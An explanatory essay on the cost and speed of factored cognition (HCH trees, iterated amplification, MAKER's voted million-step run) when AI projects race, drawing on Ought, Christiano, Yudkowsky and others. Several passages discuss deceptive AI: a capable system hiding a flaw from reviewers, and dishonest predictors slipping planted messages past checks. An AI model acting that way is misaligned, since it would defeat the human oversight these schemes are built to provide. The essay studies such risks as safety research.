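# The cost and speed of decomposed AI work when rival projects are racing

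## What is decomposed cognition, and what does its overhead consist of?

Decomposed cognition is solving a problem by splitting it into subtasks for separate workers, each of whom sees only part of the whole. The workers can be people, AI systems or both. Writers on AI safety mostly call the idea factored cognition, the name used on *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought. A unified agent, by contrast, is one AI system that keeps the whole task in a single context (the text it can take into account at once) and works through it in one loop.

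A unified agent designing a space telescope would get the requirements, read, calculate, simulate, revise, and hand over a finished design. Under decomposed cognition, a person or program breaks the design into thousands of pieces, such as how thick a strut has to be, whether a hinge will still open in the cold, or whether two mass budgets add up. A limited AI system takes each piece and sees little beyond what that piece needs. Each piece is a checkable subtask, meaning that it is small enough for a person or a simple test to tell whether the answer is right. Engineers already trust some very large projects on roughly these grounds. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which people expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they hadn't watched a string of similar telescopes succeed.

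Decomposition is attractive for safety because nobody has to trust one very capable system with everything. A system able to design the telescope alone might also be able to hide a flaw in it from every reviewer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) adds that when each step has a narrow purpose, people can restrict what the system sees and touches, audit it, and run several agents independently on the same step, which makes collusion harder. The practical objection is that all this costs more.

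### Why the cost might matter

Overhead would be only a nuisance if there were no hurry. There is a hurry because some people want to use very capable AI for a "pivotal act", an action that ends the period in which a rival's unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe. The definition on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, is somewhat broader and includes any event that settles a win or drastically raises the chance of one. An AI that scanned fifty researchers' brains and ran the copies ten thousand times faster than life would qualify, even though the copies would still have to solve the alignment problem. A sealed machine that could only certify mathematical theorems would not, because nobody has named a theorem whose proof would change the situation.

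Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that time is short because the chips are everywhere and people keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to, though this is a judgement for which he gives no derivation. A project's lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when its nearest rival does, and any delay caused by splitting the work has to be no longer than this lead.

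### Humans consulting humans

In the purest version of the proposal, the workers are human. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". One commenter on his post gives the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it, but sees that he could if he had three lemmas, so he sends each lemma to a copy. A copy that finds its lemma too hard asks for smaller lemmas, until some copy can write out a proof and the results are passed back up. This works only if the questions get smaller at each step. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and none of them does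 any work. Nobody can build HCH, because it requires unlimited copies of a person, each frozen while the copies below him think. The practical route towards it is iterated distillation and amplification. Distillation means training one model to give directly the answers that a slower, larger arrangement would give. The new model then replaces the copies in a further arrangement, and the cycle repeats.

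### The three resources

Splitting a task uses compute, human review and calendar time. The overhead multiplier for each is the amount the decomposed approach uses divided by the amount a unified agent uses to get the same result. The three multipliers can be very different for the same task, so "ten times the overhead" means little unless the resource is specified.

For language models, the most convenient measure of compute is the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes and the unit in which sellers price its use. Some of the extra tokens are predictable, since every subtask needs instructions, every worker has to read background that a unified agent would have read once, and checks and repeated attempts add more. Duplication is less obvious. In the conjecture example, different branches of the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because no copy of Hugh knows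 what the others are doing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes similar duplication in a commercial product, where a lead agent, or orchestrator, divides a research question among other agents, called subagents. When early versions of the orchestrator gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

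Human review is the time people spend judging pieces of work, measured in person-hours. A unified agent's output also needs some review, even if only an inspection of the finished design. Splitting the work makes each item easier to judge but produces many more items.

Calendar time is the odd one out, since splitting can save it. Computer scientists describe the possibilities with two quantities. Work is the total computation. Depth (also called span) is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and no amount of hardware can finish the job faster than that. A draft textbook, *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, puts the relation like this, with *W* for work, *D* for depth, *P* for the number of processors and *T* for the running time:

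max(*W*/*P*, *D*) ≤ *T* ≤ O(*W*/*P* + *D*)

The O means "up to a constant factor". With few processors the total work sets the time. With many, the depth does.

Here is a small case with invented numbers, a folding boom for the telescope that consists of six parts:

| Step | Hours | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the boom and specify six parts | 1 | nothing |
| Design the parts | 2 each | the plan |
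| Check the parts | 1 each | the part in question |
| Fit the parts together | 2 | all six checks |

The work is 1 + 12 + 6 + 2 = 21 hours. The depth is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 hours, and six agents working in parallel can finish in that time, while two agents need 12 hours. Suppose a unified agent would have needed 14 hours, because it writes no specifications, runs no separate checks and already knows the parts when it combines them. The overhead multiplier is then 21/14, or 1.5, for compute and 6/14, or about 0.43, for calendar time with six agents.

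If each part instead depends on the checked dimensions of the part before it, as parts of real machines often do, the subtasks and total work stay the same but the depth rises to 21 hours. The decomposed approach is then 1.5 times slower than the unified agent, however many agents work on it.

If the parts stay independent but one person checks them all, she receives six parts at hour 3 and finishes at hour 9, so the boom is ready at hour 11 instead of hour 6. Human review can therefore delay the work when reviewers are scarce.

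Long chains occur in practice. Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER and gave it the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves. Each agent received the current position, made one move and passed the new position on. Several agents voted on every move, but the votes could run in parallel, so the voting multiplied the work but added little to the depth. The running time still grows in proportion to the number of moves, because in this design no move can start until the previous one is done.

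### Competitiveness and alignment taxes

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) separates three properties that people had been conflating. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as rival systems, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less than they do to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can create it sooner than rivals, or not much later. In what he called a hot take, Kokotajlo rated iterated distillation and amplification as decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance.

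The other vocabulary is that of taxes. An alignment tax, in the definition on LessWrong, is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned compared with building an unaligned one, whether in developer time, compute or lost performance. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides it up:

- The performance tax is the ability a system loses through alignment. Leike prefers to restate it as the extra compute needed at run time to win the ability back.
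- The development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the system, including researchers' time and pay for human feedback. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, he guessed 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3.
- The time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. It was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the team had code and data to reuse.

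Kokotajlo's and Leike's categories correspond only loosely to compute, calendar time and human review, and the differences matter in a race. Kokotajlo's date and Leike's time to deployment both measure how long it takes to have the system. Decomposed cognition may do rather well on that measure because it can use existing models. MAKER, for example, ran on a small commercial model that its builders did not train. The delays in decomposed cognition come mostly later, while the system is doing the job. Kokotajlo counts speed as part of performance, so by his definitions a slow tree of subtasks is performance-uncompetitive even if its makers had it ready before anyone else. Both delays add to the time a project needs to carry out a decisive act.

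| Resource | In Kokotajlo's terms | In Leike's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute while the task runs | cost | performance tax, restated as compute |
| Calendar time to build the system | date | time to deployment |
| Calendar time to do the task | performance (speed) | no close match |
| Human feedback during training | cost | development tax |
| Human review during the task | cost, and speed if work queues | no close match |

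The acceptable performance tax depends on the setting. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch, but automated alignment research doesn't compete for customers. If the research would cost 1% of the development budget of a new AI system before tax, a 1,000% tax brings it to 11%, which a developer could pay. He concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable there, though time to deployment would still matter. A decisive act is financially similar to the research case, but it is also under time pressure.

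### Splitting for speed and splitting for checking

Most commercial multi-agent systems split work to get more of it done quickly. Anthropic's orchestrator starts three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, and Anthropic says this parallelism cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Each subagent gets an objective, searches in its own loop, decides what to follow up and returns a summary. People can inspect the finished report, but the design doesn't require that a person be able to judge each step a subagent took, and getting more work done quickly doesn't depend on it.

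Ought's sketch of a literature review shows how a similar job can be split so that its parts can be checked. To decide whether iron supplements would help somebody, the process clarifies the question, lists candidate papers, and then asks of each paper whether its subjects resemble the person, whether it is a randomised trial, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. It discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest. Each answer is meaningful on its own, so a person can supervise it without knowing how the review will turn out. Ought considers reducing a long task to short, independently meaningful ones the fundamental problem to solve.

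Dividing a system into parts does not by itself make the parts checkable. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how a move changes it and one that estimates its value. But all three were trained together to win games, and Ought points out that the network predicting the effect of moves need not contain anything a person would recognise as a model of the game. Ought also expects constant pressure towards this kind of training, because training a whole system end to end can almost always improve its performance on any single measure. The parts then stop making sense in isolation, so keeping them checkable means giving up that improvement.

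Someone splitting a task for speed divides it where the parts are independent and stops when further splitting no longer saves time. Someone splitting it for checking has to continue until each piece is small enough to judge, even if the pieces then depend on one another and must run in sequence. The measured cost of a commercial system could therefore be too low or too high an estimate for a safety proposal, because it leaves out most of the checking but includes a lot of wide searching that a checked design might not need.

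Yudkowsky doubts that the second kind of splitting can achieve a decisive act at all. He argues that such an act would rest on things the AI has worked out about the world and humans have not, so humans could not follow its consequences, and that no output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough. A defender of decomposition would reply that people need to check only the pieces. If Yudkowsky is right, there is no overhead multiplier to estimate, because the decomposed approach never produces the same result.

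### Overhead compared with what?

An overhead multiplier depends on its baseline, which people often leave out. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, but a single agent already uses about four times as many. Going from one agent to many therefore multiplies token use by a little under four (15/4). Even this figure isn't strictly an overhead multiplier, because the results differed. The multi-agent system outperformed the single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation, and the single agent failed to find the answer when asked to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

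Leike's own illustration has a similar inconsistency. He writes that always running a model twice and keeping the better answer is a 100% tax, and that running it four times on a tenth of all tasks is a 40% tax. The first figure counts only the extra run. Counted the same way, the second should be 30%.

MAKER's overhead varies the most depending on what it is compared with. Earlier experiments had found that models writing out the whole solution go wrong after at most a few hundred moves. Such a model fails however much is spent on it, so a million voted steps are good value by comparison. But Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one could also just write code that solves the puzzle. They deliberately excluded tools to test how well models execute instructions over a very long run. A unified agent that could write and run a program would presumably need only a few lines, and MAKER's overhead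 in tokens is enormous compared with that agent.

In a race, the relevant baseline is whatever system the rival is currently running, and that changes over time. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 gave a larger performance gain than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7. A project that uses up its lead building a carefully decomposed system on last year's model may be competing with a unified agent built on this year's.

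## How large does a tree of human consultations have to be?

The size of an HCH tree depends on how many questions each person passes on and on how many levels of people there are. Let each person divide her question into *b* smaller ones, for *d* levels below the top. One person sits at the top, *b* people on the next level, *b*² on the level after that, and *b*^*d* at the bottom, where they answer without consulting anyone. The total number of people, or nodes, is

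*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

Multiplying by *b* moves every term up one place, so the 1 disappears and *b*^(*d*+1) appears at the end. Subtracting the original sum leaves *bN* − *N* = *b*^(*d*+1) − 1, which gives

*N* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1)

In the two trees below, everyone asks ten questions. The node counts are exact, but the ten minutes per person, 5,000 tokens per node and two minutes per model call are assumptions. A person-year is 2,000 working hours.

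| | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,111,111 | 11,111,111,111 |
| Human time | about 93 person-years | about 926,000 person-years |
| Tokens, if a language model fills every node | 5.6 billion | 56 trillion |
| Cost at $1 per million tokens | about $5,600 | about $56 million |
| Cost at $10 per million tokens | about $56,000 | about $560 million |
| Calendar time with unlimited parallel calls | 26 minutes | 42 minutes |

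Sellers charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and they change their prices often, so the costs here are based on two round prices instead of any particular model's.

When each person asks ten questions, 90% of the nodes are in the bottom layer, so the cost depends mostly on how small a question has to be before somebody can answer it directly. If the people at the bottom could answer questions ten times larger, that layer would be unnecessary and the cost would fall by 90%. The cost also depends heavily on how many questions each person asks. A depth-10 tree has about 12 million nodes if everyone asks five questions, roughly 900 times fewer than if everyone asks ten.

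### Why the deep tree is fast

A node that splits a question makes one call to write the smaller questions and another to combine the answers. A node at the bottom makes one call. The longest chain in the deeper tree is therefore ten calls down, one at the bottom and ten back up. At two minutes each, these 21 calls take 42 minutes. The deeper tree takes ten thousand times as much work as the depth-6 tree, but its longest chain is less than twice as long.

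Unlimited parallelism is a strong assumption. The bottom layer alone would require ten billion simultaneous calls, or about 420 billion tokens per second. A project that could run a million calls at once would need about 17 days for the deeper tree, nearly all of it spent waiting for hardware.

The tree also finishes in 42 minutes only if every node sends out its ten questions together. People often want to see some answers before deciding what to ask next. Suppose each node asks five questions, reads the answers, and then asks five more. The tree has the same number of nodes, but each level has to wait for two rounds from the level below, so the chain of calls that must run one after another roughly doubles with every level. It comes to 4 × 2^*d* − 3 calls, which take about eight hours at depth 6 and nearly six days at depth 10. If every node asked its questions one at a time, no calls could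 run in parallel, and the depth-10 tree would take more than 42,000 years.

### How large people have imagined it

In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, someone asked him what a tree could do if each person had one day and ten queries, and the tree had ten levels in total. He guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity if people could pass each other pointers to stored material, but added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has nine levels below the top person and about 1.1 billion people, each working for a day. At 250 working days a year, that is about 4.4 million person-years of work, though it would take only about ten days if everyone asked all their questions at once.

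Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives a much larger number. To show how much thinking an ordinary mind might need to match an exceptional one, Zhu supposed that someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem from arithmetic in 2,000 years, and that each step down of 20 IQ points makes a person a hundred times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 is three steps down and would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. With ten questions per node and ten minutes per question, a tree of depth 14 would contain that much thought. It would cost around $560 billion at $1 per million tokens, and with unlimited hardware it would finish in 58 minutes. The hundredfold steps are Zhu's guesses, and the conversion assumes that two billion years of thinking can be cut into ten-minute pieces with nothing lost,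 which critics dispute.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and John Wentworth, a critic of the approach, argued about whether a business owner with no legal training could produce a good contract by consulting copies of himself. Shah suggested that perhaps 2^100 copies, or about 1.3 × 10^30 people, could draft it as well as an expert. No price per token makes that affordable. Shah was describing what a hundred rounds of iterated distillation and amplification would approximate if each agent could ask two subquestions, not proposing to run such a tree. He thought it would probably be a relatively bad approximation.

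### Paying for depth in training rounds

Iterated amplification avoids running the whole tree by collapsing it one level at a time:

1. Start with a model, A0, that can answer simple questions.
2. Amplify it. A person splits a harder question into ten, A0 answers each one, and she combines the answers. The result is what a tree of depth 1 would give, and it costs 11 nodes' worth of work.
3. Distil it. Do this for many questions and train a new model, A1, to give the combined answer directly, in a single call.
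4. Repeat with A1 answering the ten subquestions. Each of its answers now stands in for 11 nodes, so the combined answer stands in for a tree of depth 2, or 111 nodes. Train A2 on those answers, and so on.

After ten rounds, if nothing has gone wrong, one call to A10 replaces a tree of 11 billion nodes. Suppose each round needs 100,000 training examples, each using 11 nodes. Ten rounds then use 11 million nodes, about a thousandth of one run of the full tree, plus the training itself. The trained model can then answer other questions too. Adding an eleventh level would make the explicit tree ten times larger but would add only one more round of training.

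Human time could still be a problem. If a person spent ten minutes on each of those examples, each round would take about 8 person-years and ten rounds about 83, nearly as much as the whole depth-6 tree. A project would want a model to learn from a smaller sample how people split questions, and then do most of the splitting itself.

Zhu describes each round as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation, because the new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the arrangement it learned from. If a round gains only half a level, depth 10 takes twenty rounds. Zhu also rejects the common view that distillation is pure imitation, because a hundred rounds of that could lose many small things that matter. In Christiano's version, the new model also gets reinforcement learning and trains on scenarios that a hostile team designs to make it misbehave. The amplified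 system examines the new model's reasoning thoroughly, but only on randomly chosen occasions, because doing so every time would be extremely expensive.

Distillation saves compute but makes the work harder to inspect. A person could in principle read any of the 11 billion exchanges in the explicit tree, whereas A10 produces only an answer. Zhu is explicit that the distilled agents are general reinforcement-learning agents whose thinking need not resemble a tree at all. This is a considerable concession for a proposal whose selling point is small, checkable pieces, and the random audits have to make up for it.

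The rounds must also happen in order, because A2's training data comes from A1. If a round took two weeks, ten rounds would take about five months and a hundred would take almost four years. Depth adds minutes to each answer in the explicit tree, but under iterated amplification it adds weeks or months before the system is ready, which is worse for a project with a short lead. A project can mix the two by training for some rounds and then running the top levels explicitly. Running two explicit levels above A10 gives the equivalent of depth 12 and takes 122 calls, two for each of the 11 nodes that split a question and one for each of the 100 questions that go to A10. One participant in the later debate over Wentworth's criticism suggested deciding this case by case, with the model answering familiar questions at once and opening up another level only for unfamiliar ones.

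Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried the training procedure in 2018 on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. They compared it with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers, and described the slowdown as modest at worst. The result was encouraging, but it came from training on toy problems for which the experimenters already had a rule for splitting the questions, so it doesn't give a slowdown factor for work where someone has to discover how to split it.

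### Yudkowsky's million and Christiano's ten

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the approach, and Christiano added replies. Much of the critique concerns whether a system made of well-meaning parts would itself be well-meaning, but three of its objections are about cost.

Christiano had described in conversation a scheme for getting trustworthy imitations of people from AI systems that might not be trustworthy. The project would train a million varied predictors in the hope that at least one was honest, compare their predictions, and test them against reality wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would mean a millionfold slowdown. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would make the plan unworkable, but he had offered the large ensemble as one option, not a requirement. There might be ways to represent the ensemble with less computation, and by then he had become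 pessimistic about the whole approach and preferred work on verification and transparency.

The amount of human data needed was another issue. A dishonest predictor could move only a millionth of its probability onto planted messages and otherwise behave perfectly. Checking it against one real person's answer then lowers its odds relative to an honest predictor by about one part in a million. A million checks lower them by a factor of about 2.7, and it takes seven million to reach a thousand to one. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million because, among a million predictors, some dishonest ones would get lucky. Each check in his setup takes a person a day of thinking, for a total of about 56,000 person-years, and he suspected that the project might have to repeat this work for every bad predictor. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of checks per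 bad predictor would be enough. He thought that even needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that a project that needs faithful imitations of people would have to wait for a more powerful AI than a rival needs to do damage. He argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than beating them, much as a person can't imitate a pocket calculator without pencil and paper despite being far cleverer than it. Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He hoped to make do with imitations that were a lot dumber than the original but still safe. Using them makes the system available earlier, but the tree then has to make up for the weaker workers, presumably by being larger.

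Yudkowsky and Christiano were close on how much slowdown would be tolerable. Yudkowsky wanted the slowdown to be more like 20 to 1 than 1,000,000 to 1, since he did not believe a careful project could be a million times ahead of the others. Christiano was stricter and wrote that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". Leike's more generous limit applied only to automated alignment research.

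These limits rule out running most trees explicitly, though this depends on how many tokens a unified agent would use for the same job. The depth-6 tree uses 5.6 billion tokens, so its compute overhead stays within a multiplier of 10 only if the unified agent would use at least about 560 million, and within 20 only if it would use at least about 280 million. For a task that a unified agent could finish in five million tokens, the tree would use over a thousand times as many. Neither man was talking about tokens, though, and a slowdown in calendar time would have to be calculated differently, since the tree may be quick.

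### What happened when Ought used people

Ought tried to get evidence by having people solve problems in pieces. The problems were ordinary puzzles and reading exercises, and the trees were tiny.

In the last two months of 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions of tree-structured question answering, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 person-hours, including some time spent discussing strategy. In all but one session the group worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and each person generally had 90 seconds before a piece of the problem passed to someone else. Questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, an overhead of at least 6 to 24 times. Ought did not specify whether it meant clock hours or person-hours.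 Person-hours seem likelier, because the group was given five questions in the one-hour second session, which works out at 1.4 to 2 person-hours each. The participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

Ought worked on two ways to reduce the work a tree requires. The organisers began using "oracles", people with full background information who directly answered the subquestions whose outcome was least in doubt, so nobody had to work through those branches. Ought was also building a program called Affable that records what a person does with a question and reuses it. A developer used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After he worked through two small examples by hand, the program could evaluate every later expression without him. Such reuse can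 remove very many nodes from a tree, but only where the subquestions are regular enough for a stored procedure to cover them, which is mostly not the case in reading comprehension.

The other experiment used a relay, suggested by Shlegeris, instead of a tree. One player works on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then hands the notes and code to the next player, who has not seen any of it before. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans) reports that 103 programmers worked a total of 48 hours between September and November 2018 (Ought's progress report at the end of that year gives 98 people, 281 attempts and about 47 hours). The programmers started 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and solved four. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

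Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working. They rightly caution against comparisons based on figures such as twelve hours per solution (48 hours divided by four). The average puzzle got only about seven turns, or 70 minutes, which may not have been enough even for one person. Not every player could have solved these puzzles alone, and the players were new to the format.

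The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in a ten-minute turn. Together they spent nearly seven hours on a kind of puzzle that takes one person an hour and a half at most. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step. The same participant made progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

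Before anyone had played, Shah predicted a slowdown of more than fifty times on a harder puzzle that might take one person five hours. That would be over 250 person-hours, or 1,500 players, more than five times the effort Ought spent on all 40 puzzles. For a 45-minute puzzle, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four and solve it alone. Shlegeris expected the slowdown to depend on the length of a turn and the type of work. He guessed it would be less than double for building the front end of a web application, where the next step is usually obvious.

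Ought's last experiment of this kind is the only one that compares different depths. Ought (2020) asked whether people who each saw a single step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. Experts wrote true and false claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, with supporting quotations and rebuttals. Judges then rated steps in isolation, and a claim passed only if every step did.

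| Depth of argument | Judgments per claim | False claims among those accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 7 | 2 of 11 | 65% |
| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotations) | 32 | 1 of 11 | 69% |

Accuracy was four percentage points higher with the second level, which took about four and a half times as many judgments. Ought says the results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly, and it chose the cut-offs for accepting a claim after seeing the data. The judges also disagreed a lot, which is why each step needed so many judges.

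When the judges accepted a false claim, it was often because a single step was still too complicated. Ought proposed making the steps simpler, which takes larger trees, and hoped eventually to get reliable verdicts at depth 5. If claims kept branching into a little over three subclaims each, as they did here, a depth-5 argument would have around 150 steps and need over 1,100 judgments to check one claim about a one-page review that an expert can read directly.

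### Are small human trees a fair test?

Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has worked in and around large organisations, thinks the trouble can be seen in ordinary life without an experiment. He calls HCH the Infinite Bureaucracy. Proponents often answer that people in a real bureaucracy have their own agendas, while the copies of Hugh would all be trying to help. Wentworth replies that most bureaucrats are already decent people trying to help, and their organisations do badly anyway. He thinks the scarce resource is a good interface, a place to divide a problem so that people can work on the two sides without constantly talking to each other, and humans are bad at finding new ones.

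The node formula assumes that every split works the first time, so it could understate the size of the tree. If each person instead has to try two ways of dividing a question to find one that works, and sends out ten subquestions each time, they ask twenty questions rather than ten. Because this doubling compounds at every level, a depth-6 tree grows from 1.1 million nodes to 67 million, about 61 times as many, and the depth-10 tree grows almost a thousandfold.

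An engineer in the same discussion wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until their understanding overlaps heavily. He said the project would collapse if they were replaced by a hundred people who each spent a tenth as long on it. He often sketched algorithms and read laser specifications on the same project, because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm.

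Defenders of HCH tend to answer objections by proposing more copies. One pointed out that a tree could spend over 99% of its effort on robustness, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other, somewhat as scientists do. This may be a fine answer about what the tree could achieve, but it makes the total work at least 100 times the useful work, before any votes to check individual steps. The same defender thought it much more plausible that such caution would make a trained system uncompetitive than that it would leave the ideal tree unreliable.

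Defenders of Ought's programme also reply that the human experiments were too small to show anything about the trees they have in mind. One defender never expected a handful of people with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read, and didn't think Ought had expected it either. The plan had always included much larger trees, with software splitting the questions and reusing earlier answers. The gap in scale is large, since the longest relay had 41 turns and a depth-6 tree has over a million. But Wentworth observes that the problems of bureaucracies get worse with size. He objects that anyone could defend any idea by saying that things might improve at some enormous scale, and he wants a separate reason to believe it.

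Shah argues that in a human organisation, the overhead of teaching everyone an elaborate way of working together grows with the number of people. If every node is the same model, the teaching has to be done only once. If it took 1,000 hours to work out a good protocol for splitting questions and passing on results, that would be about ten hours for each of the hundred or so players in Ought's relay, but about three seconds for each node of a depth-6 tree. If the protocol is a page of instructions, though, every node also has to use tokens to read it. Wentworth accepted this argument, but thought that if so much depended on it, proponents ought to be testing such protocols on people already.

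## What does it cost to make every small step reliable?

Errors compound when steps depend on each other. If each step goes right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the result, the chance that *s* steps all go right is *p*^*s*. At 99% per step, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. For a million steps, it is a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros. A 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error requires each step to fail only about once in ten million attempts.

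Trees of consultations have the same problem. Suppose one person in a million gives a disastrous answer, and a single one ruins the final answer. The depth-6 tree, with its 1.1 million people, would then fail about two-thirds of the time.

A project could wait for a model that almost never errs, or it could have several agents do each step and compare their answers, which takes more compute but doesn't require a better model. Meyerson and colleagues tested the second approach on a large scale with their system, MAKER.

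### How MAKER checks a step

In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Besides the current position, each of MAKER's agents sees the rules, a strategy and the previous move. For each move, MAKER goes through the following steps:

1. Several copies of the model independently answer with a move and the position that results.
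2. A program throws out any response that is too long or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.
3. The program counts identical answers and accepts the first one that is *k* votes ahead of every other. If none is far enough ahead, it asks for more votes.
4. The accepted position goes to the agent responsible for the next move.

Red-flagging treats a long answer as a sign of a likely error. Roughly one in a thousand short responses contained an error, compared with about one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens. In one long response, the model missed that disk 2 was under disk 1, found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

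To work out how reliable the vote is, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer. The correct answer's lead then rises by one with probability *p* and falls by one with probability 1 − *p*, like a gambler's winnings, until one side is *k* ahead. The correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99, the odds of a single vote being wrong are 1 to 99. If the required lead is 2, the odds of the wrong answer winning are 1 to 99², and each further vote of lead divides them by 99 again. The chance that all *s* steps go right is

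*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

Solving this for the smallest lead that reaches a target probability *t* gives

*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up

For the cost, note that each vote raises the correct answer's lead by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. If one response costs *c* and a fraction *v* of responses survive red-flagging, then

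expected cost ≈ *c* *s* *k* / (*v*(2*p* − 1))

For a task of a million steps, with *p* = 0.99, a target of 90% and no discarded responses, the numerator in the formula for *k* is about −16.1 and the denominator about −4.6, so *k* is 3.5, which rounds up to 4. Each step needs 4/0.98 votes on average, so the whole task costs about 4.1 times as much as one unchecked pass. Because of the rounding, a lead of 4 beats the target and succeeds 99% of the time, whereas a lead of 3 would succeed only 36% of the time.

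The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. It is 2 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million, 5 for a billion and 7 for a trillion. That is why the total cost grows as *s* ln *s*, where the *s* comes from the steps and the ln *s* from the votes on each one. The cost is much more sensitive to the quality of the individual votes, as this table for a million steps and a 90% target shows:

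| Chance that a vote is right | Required lead | Cost relative to one unchecked pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 75% | 15 | 30 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 402 | about 20,000 |

Once a model is right more than about 90% of the time, its price matters more than its remaining errors. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the price and error rate of a range of models and found that small ones without extended reasoning were the best value. Because the task needs a million calls, a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more overall even if it had never made a mistake.

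### Why not give each agent more steps?

If an agent does *m* steps in one response, its vote is useful only if all of them are right, which happens with probability *p*^*m*. For a thousand steps at 99%, only one response in 23,000 is right throughout, and the project has to pay for all the others. The cost formula becomes (again with no discards)

expected cost ≈ *c* *s* *k* / (*p*^(*m*−1)(2*p* − 1))

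so the cost grows exponentially with *m*. For a million steps at 99% and a 90% target, it works out as follows:

| Steps per agent | Required lead | Cost relative to one unchecked pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | about 47,000 |

One step per agent isn't the cheapest arrangement here. With ten steps per agent, only a tenth as many votes have to come out right, so the required lead falls to 3, and few of the responses contain an error. The formula also leaves out a saving, since an agent doing ten steps would read its instructions once instead of ten times. But it assumes that a model is as accurate on its tenth step as on its first, and Meyerson and colleagues point out that assuming only one rival answer is very generous for large groups. None of this overturns the result they emphasise, that cost explodes with large groups. But a project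 that only wanted to save compute would probably try groups of several steps, and the main reason to choose single steps would be that they are easier to inspect.

### The million-move run

The shortest solution with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, aimed for a 95% chance of success, and calculated that a three-vote lead would be enough. MAKER made every move correctly. Most moves needed only the first three votes, so the run took little more than three times the compute of an unchecked pass.

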